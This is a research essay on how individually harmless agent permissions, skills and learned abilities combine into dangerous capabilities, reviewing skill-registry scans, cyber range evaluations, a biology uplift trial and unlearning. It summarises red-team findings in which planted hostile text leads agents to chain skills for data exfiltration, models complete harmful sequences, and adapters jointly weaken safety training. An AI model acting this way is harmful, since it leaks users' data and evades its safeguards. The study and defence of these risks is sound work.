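Permissions that are acceptable alone can also be unsafe together. Many companies, for example, don't let one employee both approve a payment and send it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar policy, under which an agent may have permission to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. Software that checks each permission separately against a list of acceptable ones will approve both. This is one route to privilege escalation, in which a user or program obtains more access than anyone meant to give it. Such policies are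 harder to enforce on agents because an agent can use a tool to create new accounts or credentials while it works, which expands its permissions without changing its list of tools.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, to see whether rules with several conditions occur in practice. In 383 of them, or 42.6 percent, at least one step depended jointly on two or more others. The share was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench.

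Joint dependencies seem common in work with several tools, but these figures don't measure danger. A harmless flight booking that requires both a price and a visa check would count as a joint dependency. The figures also don't measure how common such dependencies are in all agent work, because the ToolBench records came from multi-tool tasks and the TaskBench records from tasks with branching steps. For ToolBench, Spera inferred the dependencies with a program and had people check a 10 percent sample.

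The second paper confusingly gives the same 42.6 percent for sessions in a telecoms system with 12 capabilities. It also treats the first paper's 38.2 percent rate as a count of cases in which two safe sets together reached something forbidden. In the first paper, this was the share of tasks with joint dependencies in which a simple planner started a step before all its conditions were met, a scheduling error that need not cause harm. Researchers have since counted risky pairs of real agent skills directly.

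The second paper's example of a real failure has a flaw too. It describes a billing agent and a payment agent, each supposedly safe, that together reach a result that the payment-card security standard forbids. But under the system's own rules, one of the payment agent's starting capabilities gives it the billing capability it was supposed to lack, so it can reach the forbidden result alone. A reviewer can easily make this mistake by checking only the capabilities an agent starts with and not the ones that follow from them.

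### Finding the rules

To find unsafe combinations in a real system, someone has to know the rules for how its skills combine, since having two skills does not mean the system can combine them.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) connects one skill's output to another skill's input only if four conditions are met. The second skill must accept that type of data, the agent must be able to see the output, the agent must be able to control the input, and there must be evidence for the connection. For example, a file reader that returns text to the agent can be connected to a network skill that accepts text from the agent. If the reader displays the file only on the owner's screen, where the agent can't see it, the two skills aren't connected.

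Spera proposes learning the rules from records of past sessions. He estimates that about 6,600 records would be enough for a system with 12 capabilities and at most two conditions per rule, but the formula in the paper gives about 415,000. Even that many might not help, because the goal is to get 95 percent of the rules right, and the dangerous rule could be among the other 5 percent. If nobody has ever used the dangerous combination, the records contain no example of it.

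There is no complete list of the capabilities in a model's weights. The experiments with string functions also showed that a model can have two skills but seldom combine them successfully until it has practised doing so. Whether a model has both skills is therefore a poor basis for a rule about what it can do.

### Capabilities that expire or sometimes fail

The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability. A real agent may lose access to a tool, or its password may expire before it gains the second capability it needs. In such cases, the model overstates what the agent can do, which is usually the safer error. The assumption is often realistic for information. If an agent reads a private file and copies it into its notes, it still has the information after the file reader is removed. Someone who later installs a network skill and checks only the currently installed skills will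 miss the possible leak.

Adding a capability also cannot make an unsafe system safe in this model, although many real safeguards are additions, such as a program that asks the user to confirm every transmission. To represent this safeguard, the analyst has to change the rule for sending data so that it also requires the user's consent. Spera acknowledges that the Datalog version does not directly cover revocable capabilities, capabilities that depend on context, or uncertain results.

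The first paper has an extension in which each rule works with some probability. A system counts as safe if the probability of reaching each forbidden capability is no higher than a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent. If u₁ and u₂ together give f 20 percent of the time, each is safe alone but the pair is unsafe. If they give f only 0.5 percent of the time, the pair also counts as safe. Further training could raise 0.5 percent to 20 percent by making the model better at combining the skills it already has. The system would become unsafe even though nobody had added a skill, so a developer would need to repeat the check after training as well as after each installation.

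Each uncertain step makes a long chain less likely to succeed, as the earlier calculation for a twenty-step task showed, but repeated attempts make at least one success more likely. A combination that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. An agent that can easily retry may therefore be dangerous even if it usually fails, unless its failures alert someone or lock it out.

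Spera offers a fast method for calculating these probabilities, but it cannot be exact for every system. Two routes to the same result may share a step, so both fail if that step fails. Calculating the reliability of such a network exactly is a well-known hard problem, even when the individual steps are independent.

*Unsafe Only in Combination* experimentally compares matched versions of the same task to estimate "superadditive risk", the extra risk that appears when ingredients such as private data and an outgoing connection are present together. Suppose harm occurs in 1 percent of trials with one ingredient, 2 percent with another and 20 percent with both. The separate risks add up to 3 percent, so the other 17 percentage points come from the combination. Checking ingredients separately can therefore mislead even when each carries some risk of its own. A reviewer could reasonably approve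 both of these ingredients and still greatly underestimate the risk of using them together.

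## How often harmless agent skills combine into a risk

Spera's proof shows that two safe skills can make an unsafe pair, but not how many real pairs are unsafe. Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count them by applying SkillReact, a measurement framework, to 1,520 agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry.

### Counting pairs in a registry

SkillReact scans each skill for eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, receiving it, reading the computer's environment settings (which often contain passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and collecting information about the system. Ten forbidden patterns each combine two or three of these capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, as in the opening example, or using credentials and sending data.

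Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. The scan flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25 percent, because the two skills' combined capabilities matched a pattern.

The number of flagged pairs is so large partly because one skill can form a forbidden pair with many others. If 200 of the 651 skills could send data and another 160 could read files, they alone would form 32,000 forbidden pairs. The actual count for this combination was 33,708, more than two thirds of all flagged pairs.

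The scan is also crude. It searches each skill's code and description for telltale expressions and assigns a capability if either contains a match. The phrase "no API keys needed" in a description can count as evidence that the skill uses credentials. To see how noisy the labels were, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills as well. Agreement between the scan and Claude averaged 0.17 across the eight capabilities, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.50 for sending data but only 0.03 for reading files, and the most common pattern depends on both.

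Scanners that look for malicious skills also seem to flag many harmless ones. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 2,887 scanner warnings. Only 0.52 percent still looked suspicious once the study took into account the code repositories the skills came from.

### The human audit

Wang and colleagues therefore treat 22.25 percent as an upper limit on what their scan can find, and they used a human audit to correct it. They randomly drew 200 hits, 20 for each pattern. A hit is a pair of skills and one pattern that the pair matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately judged every hit, and then a person reviewed all 200. A hit counted as a real risk if both skills actually had the capabilities in question and some plausible task could lead to the harm.

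The auditor accepted 39 cases, or 19.5 percent. But rare patterns had as many cases in the sample as common ones, so the researchers weighted each pattern by its share of all hits:

| Pattern | Share of all hits | Judged real | Contribution to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads files, sends data | 42.7% | 2 of 20 | 4.3 points |
| Reads environment settings, sends data | 22.6% | 5 of 20 | 5.6 points |
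| Uses credentials, sends data | 17.2% | 5 of 20 | 4.3 points |
| Reads files, uses credentials, sends data | 8.9% | 5 of 20 | 2.2 points |
| The other six patterns | 8.6% | 22 of 120 | 1.8 points |
| Total | 100% | 39 of 200 | 18.2% |

About one hit in five or six was a real risk, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 27.4 percent. The interval is wide because a few cases strongly affect the overall rate. One more real risk among the 20 cases in the first row would have raised it by 2.1 percentage points.

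The interval doesn't cover mistakes by the auditor. The only auditor saw both models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The models may have been right, or their agreement may have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the audit needs a second person who judges the cases without seeing the models' answers.

### From hits to pairs

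A pair of skills can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits, or about 1.7 each. If 18.2 percent of the hits are real, that is about 14,356. The number of risky pairs depends on how many of those real hits belong to the same pair.

Every risky pair has at least one real hit, so there can't be more risky pairs than real hits. This caps the share of risky pairs at 14,356 / 211,575, or 6.78 percent. The cap doesn't depend on how hits overlap, but it does assume that the audit's 18.2 percent is correct. The cap would be about 4.2 percent at the low end of the audit's interval and about 10.2 percent at the high end.

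Multiplying the 22.25 percent of pairs that the scan flagged by 18.2 percent gives a lower estimate of 4.05 percent, or about 8,567 pairs. Wang and colleagues state that this assumes a pair's hits are either all real or all false. The calculation also requires risky pairs to have about as many hits as the other flagged pairs. They may well have more, since any pair that matches the three-capability pattern in the table also matches two of the shorter ones. If risky pairs had three real hits each, there would be only about 4,800, or 2.3 percent. The data therefore don't support an estimate much more precise than "a few percent."

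Even if only a few percent of pairs are risky, someone who installs many skills could end up with at least one. Ten skills drawn at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, of which about 1.8 would be risky on average if the rate is 4 percent. But people don't install skills at random, and the study had no data on which skills they use together. It also left out risks that need three skills and any that the ten patterns don't describe.

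### Stricter tests find far fewer

A risky pair in this sense has the capabilities needed for harm, but data may have no practical way to pass from one skill to the other. The KnotScryer tool, from *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, looks for such routes. It searched 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review and found 612 dangerous chains. The researchers then tested the chains on an isolated network, using three agent programs and three models. They planted hostile text in outside content that the first skill would read. The agent then ran the last skill in the chain in 79.2 percent of tests, each of which allowed up to two attempts.

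KnotScryer reported 612 chains among the about 92 million pairs that 13,598 skills can form, but it seems to miss most of the combinations that work. For 1,062 popular skills, it reported 13 chains, while the researchers found 829,462 candidate links by matching risk labels. When they tested 500 of these candidates, chosen at random, 16.5 percent of the tests succeeded. The rate ranged from 40.8 percent with the agent program Hermes to 1.6 percent with OpenCode. Even at 1.6 percent, the full list would contain roughly 13,000 working links.

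Whether the skills in the 612 chains count as harmless depends heavily on the reviewer. All the skills had passed ClawHub's review, but a separate scanner from Cisco rated every skill safe in only 84 of the chains. In nearly all the others, it had flagged at least one skill as unsafe.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner, which must quote evidence from the skills for every step of a suspected combination, reported two combinations. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations to a skill that sends Slack messages. The researchers confirmed both with working attacks, and believe they are the first to report a vulnerability of this kind between real, benign skills from separate developers. In the same collection, independent analysts confirmed 53 findings within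 individual skills. Dangerous combinations therefore exist in widely used collections, but they were found much less often than ordinary faults in single skills.

### Whether models use what they have

A route from one skill to another matters only if the model takes it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this by directly asking for a sequence of actions that matched a forbidden pattern. They put the text of two real skills in the model's system prompt, gave it a file reader and a command line, and turned off the usual permission prompts. They counted a trial if the model issued the commands, whether or not the commands would have caused harm.

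The researchers chose 13 pairs of skills that all included the same popular note-taking skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials and issued all of it in 36. They then compared three Claude models under cleaner conditions, with nine trials each. Haiku issued the whole sequence every time, Opus 4.7 stopped partway in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

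These trials can't show whether the skills contributed to the result, because the request alone might have been enough. So, as a control, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They tested six models from other developers, with three runs each, and judged only the models' written replies.

| Installed skills | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
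| The note-taking skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models were no more likely to comply when given the flagged pair of skills than when given an unrelated pair, and they complied most often when they had no skills. The skills' extra text may have distracted the models or made them more cautious, though with only six models the drop in compliance could also be partly chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that installed skills determine what an agent is able to do, but that whether it does so depends on the model's disposition.

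The control has two important limits. It didn't include the Claude models, which differed sharply from each other, so it doesn't show whether Haiku would have behaved the same way without the skills. The request also spelled out the prohibited sequence, so the user had already worked out the combination. The more worrying case is an ordinary task in which the model combines the skills itself.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 cases in which one skill could find a target, such as a file or a device, and another could act on it. The request described a legitimate task and didn't tell the agent to link the skills in a harmful way. Averaged over nine models, the harmful result occurred in 33.6 percent of trials with both skills installed, and almost never with only one. Explicitly telling the agent to use both skills raised the rate only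 to 35.9 percent.

The near-zero rate with one skill partly reflects the scoring, which counted a trial only if the agent acted on the same target that the other skill had found. The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-V4 produced the harmful result in 91.5 percent of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1 percent, GPT-5.4 in 4.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. All of them had the same skills, so the results support Wang and colleagues' distinction between what an agent can reach and what it does. They also suggest that newer models aren't always safer, since GPT-5.5 produced the harmful result far more often than GPT-5.4. The experiment was simulated, without the permission checks that a real agent might have.

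Xie and colleagues also tested combinations that a scan for permissions would probably miss. In one test, a model had to decide whether to approve risky requests. The average approval rate was 15.7 percent when the surrounding text was unrelated, and 34.0 percent when another skill had supplied a favourable assessment that stopped short of giving permission. The assessment made approval look more reasonable without giving the agent any new access.

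How a model behaves also depends on the test, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement. When Wang and colleagues used abstract descriptions of skills instead of real ones, Sonnet 4.6 attempted forbidden actions in 10 of 27 trials, more than Haiku or Opus. In the KnotScryer tests, where the user's request looked ordinary and the hostile text came from outside content, Sonnet completed the chain in 75.1 percent of cases. Its refusals in the direct test may therefore mainly show that it recognises openly harmful requests.

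Testing one model's disposition also doesn't account for other models a user might have. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that an adversary can combine several models, each judged safe, for a misuse that none of them enables alone.

### When the agent already has the parts

The no-skills result also raises the possibility that a general agent doesn't need the installed skills. An agent with an unrestricted command line can usually read files, start programs and use the network, so adding or removing a file reader or a network skill changes little about what it can access.

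Skills don't usually come with limits that would change this. A skill can declare which tools it needs, but Gandhi and colleagues assume in their threat model that the declaration doesn't restrict the skill. What can run depends on the agent program's overall permissions. The 4 percent estimate is therefore most useful for agents that can reach files, accounts and networks only through their skills. For an agent with broad permissions, a scan of its skills may report as new a danger that existed before anyone installed them.

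An installed skill can still supply something the agent lacks, such as access to a company's Slack account or instructions for an unusual procedure. How much it adds depends on the task. On the real software engineering tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), 92 of 98 skills had no detectable effect, and the overall pass rate rose only from 76.59 to 76.93 percent. On the wider range of work in *SkillsBench* (2026), carefully chosen skills improved the performance of all 18 combinations of model and agent program, and three that the researchers examined more closely gained 18.2 to 24.8 points. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills generally help smaller models more than larger ones.

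This suggests that strong agents can often already cause harm by combining common operations, such as reading and sending. A skill is more likely to matter when the harm requires a particular account or specialised knowledge. As models improve, they will probably need fewer skills to supply the knowledge, but someone will still have to give them access to the account.

### Permissions and learned skills

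The pair counts support premise 3 for agent skills, at least for harms such as leaked data. They are much weaker evidence about skills in a model's weights, because permissions are easier to combine than learned skills. An agent that can read a file and send a message only has to copy text from the file into the message. A model may need practice before it can combine learned skills, as with Yuan and colleagues' string functions.

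The rate also doesn't apply to the skills in a model's weights. It depends on how many ClawHub skills read files, use credentials or send data, and on which combinations the researchers chose to forbid. Without a comparable list of a model's skills, researchers can't count the pairs.

A model that has learned to refuse a request may still have all the skills to carry it out. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters that are harmless separately can weaken a model's safety training when combined. The model can then become more dangerous without gaining any new skill, so a reviewer who checked only which skills each adapter added could miss the problem.

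## What cyber and biology tests show about combined skills

Researchers can't count the risky pairs among a model's learned skills, but they can take a dangerous capability and investigate where it came from. If it came from ordinary skills such as programming, a developer could create it unintentionally, and there might be nothing obviously dangerous to leave out of the model's training. The ability to attack computer systems is the best-documented case.

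### Where Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected technology and security firms, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

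Anthropic's models suddenly became much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A broader test graded results on five levels of severity. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest levels about twice as often as Opus 4.6. It also reached the highest level ten times, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third.

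*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that what concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests was the model's ability to both build the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The model didn't need an expert to direct it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

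This is close to what the argument predicts, but it is the developer's own explanation, and Anthropic did not test it by training a copy of the model without one of the contributing skills. The word "explicitly" also does not rule out indirect training. The training text presumably included plenty about security, and a model that practises repairing software also practises finding what is wrong with it. Mythos Preview may therefore have learned much of an attacker's work from training that seemed harmless.

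Carlini and colleagues have good evidence that the model wasn't only recalling known attacks. Many of the flaws it found were previously unknown, so no training document can have described them. It could still have recognised a familiar type of flaw in an unfamiliar program, and these results don't show how new its combinations of skills were.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests individual cyber skills separately from the ability to combine them. In each of its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, a model must carry out a long attack in which each stage makes the next possible. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

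AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview finished this range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The models' scores were closer on some of the narrow tasks. Mythos Preview solved more than 85 percent of the tasks at the second-easiest of four difficulty levels, and UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that several other leading models did about as well.

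A month later, AISI tested a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10.

These results are evidence about chaining, but they are weak evidence on whether harmless skills can combine into a dangerous capability. The narrow tasks are already small attacks, so a reviewer is unlikely to call the skills they test harmless. Anthropic's account of general improvements is more relevant to premise 3, although the evidence for it is weaker.

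### What the results imply about each step

Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, errors are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of finishing is p³². Then:

- 3 in 10 implies p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3 percent
- 6 in 10 implies p = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4 percent

So a gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the success rate of the whole sequence. A developer who tested each step separately might dismiss such a gain as noise. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, which fall from 3.7 to 1.6 percent of steps.

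The samples are too small to take these figures literally. Together, the two versions of Mythos Preview finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still account for at least 6 of those 9 by chance about 18 percent of the time.

The steps also don't seem to be equally hard. If they were, a model that finished 30 percent of its attempts would complete about 18 steps per attempt on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, compared with the 12 or so expected if all steps were equally hard. A few later steps may have been especially difficult, or the model may have used up its budget before finishing.

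When some steps are harder than others, a model can double its completion rate without getting better at combining skills. A model that is perfect at 31 steps and succeeds at the one remaining step 30 percent of the time finishes 3 attempts in 10. It could reach 6 in 10 by doubling its success rate on that step, with no change in how well it does the others or joins them together.

Real agents can also recover from mistakes, which matters even more. Suppose a model succeeds on 81 percent of its tries at each step and can try each step twice. It gets past each step about 96.4 percent of the time and completes the whole task about 31 percent of the time. With a third try at each step, it would complete the task about 80 percent of the time, despite knowing nothing new and being no better on any single try. This example assumes that the tries are independent, but a model that misunderstands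 the network may make the same mistake every time.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. A model's success rate therefore depends partly on how much an attacker can spend on tokens.

### Models with similar parts

AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is more informative about joining steps. It covers models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the 32-step range, however, it matched Opus 4.6 only until step 11 and then stalled, getting no further than the older Opus 4.5.

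This is what we would expect if GLM-5.2 had the separate skills but was worse at using them together. But the narrow tasks test only some of the skills that the range requires, and GLM-5.2 may have lacked one of the others. AISI notes that we can't tell from where a model stalls whether it couldn't do that step or couldn't keep a long plan going. It also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

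The strongest models show a similar gap. AISI's six longest narrow tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Yet GPT-5.5 failed to finish the range in 7 of 10 attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview failed in 4 of 10. Because the range's steps differ from the narrow tasks, we can't use these numbers to calculate how much accuracy the models lost by combining steps.

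None of the tests show that the models could break into a well-defended company. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, have no active defenders, and don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in June 2026 that sceptics make a similar point about GPT-5.5, because it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release led to no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what the model can do, though, since safeguards, defenders' work or a lack of determined attackers could also explain it.

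### Tools, persistence and data

Better tools are the easiest other explanation to set aside. Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws with Mythos Preview using the same simple scaffolding (the software around the model) as they had with earlier models, so new scaffolding can't explain its better results in those searches. Tools may still matter outside the laboratory, where an attacker can build much more elaborate scaffolding.

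Persistence is harder to separate from skill. All the leading models had the same maximum budget on the range, but a model that gives up early or repeats a failed idea gets less from it. Persistence is a general ability, and Anthropic includes autonomy in its explanation. The role of persistence therefore supports the view that the danger came from general improvements over the view that the model got better at combining skills.

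Training on security material is the most serious alternative explanation for the gains in cyber performance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that two developers reached similar results within weeks, and that AISI took GPT-5.5's performance as a sign that the gains are not limited to one family of models. This is consistent with general progress, but both companies may also have trained on similar security material.

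A comparison of two later Anthropic models suggests that such material does matter. In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and development. But in September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 is at least as good as Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at cyber tasks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

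If that is right, two models with similar general ability can differ a lot in how dangerous they are. But ability at AI research is only one measure of general ability, and Opus 5 may be weaker in other ways that matter for cyber attacks. Both accounts could also be true, since general improvements could bring a model to a dangerous level and practice with security material could then take it well beyond that.

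I think general improvement is the most likely cause of the April jump, mainly because improvement also appeared in many other fields and the people who knew the training data gave that explanation. It is plausible that Mythos Preview made the jump by recombining skills, but much less certain.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, a model can't do the whole job because a person has to do the physical lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices with this work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a virology workflow. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

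The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a person with models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

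People with models got further, but they did not complete the full sequence more often. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models also seemed to help with growing cells: 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others.

A missing hands-on skill can explain this pattern. Suppose a task requires both correct instructions and careful handling, and only 7 percent of novices can manage the handling. Even perfect instructions can't raise the novices' success rate above 7 percent. In Spera's model, this task is a rule with two conditions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches handling better than text.

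The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one task, so handling wasn't the only obstacle. A person who already has the practical skill might benefit much more from good advice. The researchers found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect on how well people grew cells, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

The trial also made the overall process easier than it would be in reality. It supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer systems.

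### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. According to summaries in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), a model reaches CB-1 when it would substantially help a person with a basic technical background make a known kind of weapon, while CB-2 concerns new kinds. A revision of the policy specified that a CB-2 model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development process, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

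Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not reach CB-2. It still gave the model broader safeguards than it gave Opus 5. These safeguards also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, is a more direct test of premise 2 than the threshold for known weapons. No training document contains the complete answer for a new weapon, so a model would have to combine what it knows in a new way or work out something it had never learned. With a known weapon, it could help a great deal by recalling and explaining what people have already written.

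Anthropic has become less confident about that test. In its June 2026 assessment, it concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR independently reviewed the same finding for Mythos 5.1 and noted that it depends on tests that require a lot of human work.

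A model can have a skill but struggle to apply it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at one kind of biological prediction, but it struggled to use its predictions in a design task. A developer who saw only the prediction score would have overestimated Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also found that Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research, which limits how far they could replace an expert.

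The CB-1 judgement can be consistent with the novice trial's results, because Anthropic was judging newer models and people with a basic technical background may have some of the practical skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic uses the judgement to decide which safeguards a model needs. For Haiku 5.5, it relied on automated tests alone, so the judgement doesn't mean that anyone has watched a person complete the work with the model's help.

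Neither the trial nor the thresholds can settle premise 3 for biology, because a model might help with a known weapon by supplying a fact that is dangerous by itself. Experiments that filter biology data out of training are a better test.

### An experiment that would isolate recombination

To tell whether a model has become better at combining skills, researchers could apply Qu's method of measuring the steps and the whole task separately. They could start the model at each step of a simulated attack, with all the earlier steps already done correctly, and record how often it completes that step. Let pᵢ be its success rate at step i, and let S be how often it finishes the whole attack from the beginning. Then

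S = J · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where J measures what happens when the model has to join the steps. If J is 1, the separate steps fully explain the result. If the steps predict 50 percent success and the model finishes 20 percent of attempts, J is 0.4.

The model would need the same software and the same limit on tries at each step in both tests, so that persistence doesn't distort the comparison. An increase in S from higher pᵢ means the model got better at the steps, while an increase in J means it got better at joining them. AISI could run this comparison on the two versions of Mythos Preview without training anything.

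Finding the cause would require control over training. A developer could filter security material out of the training data for several copies of one model, then give some copies extra practice on long projects in an unrelated field, such as data analysis. If this practice raised J on the simulated attack without changing performance on the individual steps, the model would have transferred a general ability to combine skills. If no copy could do the steps without security material, the data explanation would be right, at least for models of that size. The experiment would be expensive, and only a few companies could run it on a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

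A biology version could use a harmless procedure and four groups of novices, who would receive practical training, help from a model, both or neither. If training and model help each did little alone but a lot together, a lack of hands-on skill would probably explain why Hong and colleagues saw so little effect. Many more novices would have to be able to finish the procedure, since nine successes spread over four groups would show almost nothing.

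## Whether removed knowledge can be rebuilt from what remains

Developers have two main ways to keep a dangerous fact out of a model. Filtering leaves documents that contain the fact out of the training data, and unlearning changes the trained model to remove the fact. Both are part-level controls, so if premise 4 is right, neither accounts for what the model could work out from its remaining knowledge.

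Rebuilding a missing fact requires inferring it from the knowledge that remains. A user can sometimes do this. It is more worrying if the model can do it alone, which requires it to combine facts it learned from separate documents.

### Joining separately learned facts

Suppose one document names Maria's husband as Tom, and another gives Tom's birthplace as Oslo. Researchers call "Where was Maria's husband born?" a two-hop question, because a model has to go from Maria to Tom and then from Tom to Oslo to answer it.

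In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models invented facts of this kind and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models could answer when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance if the two facts had appeared only in separate documents, but they could answer if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

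A later version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found, however, that without writing out any reasoning, models could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pre-training. The failure with two invented facts may therefore have more to do with how fine-tuning stores new facts than with a general inability to combine facts without written reasoning.

This inability wouldn't offer much protection anyway, since many recent models write out their reasoning, although a monitor could then read the deduction.

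A model can also infer something that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without any written reasoning or examples in the prompt. A filter for documents naming Paris would have removed none of the fine-tuning data. But the researchers found that such inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

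The example favours the model because distances to a few known cities are enough to locate a point on a map. Scattered documents about a difficult procedure may not determine the missing step so precisely.

Models can also learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that judged whole documents would probably have classed them as English and kept them. The French was in the training data, so GPT-2 didn't have to deduce it, but a developer who thought the data contained only English would have been as surprised as if it had.

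### Deleting a fact and what supports it

Suppose a model knows that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Cora's father, and that Ann is Cora's grandmother. If a developer deletes only the last fact, anyone who can get the first two from the model can easily work it out. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls deleting only the target fact superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough of the supporting facts that the target no longer follows from the rest.

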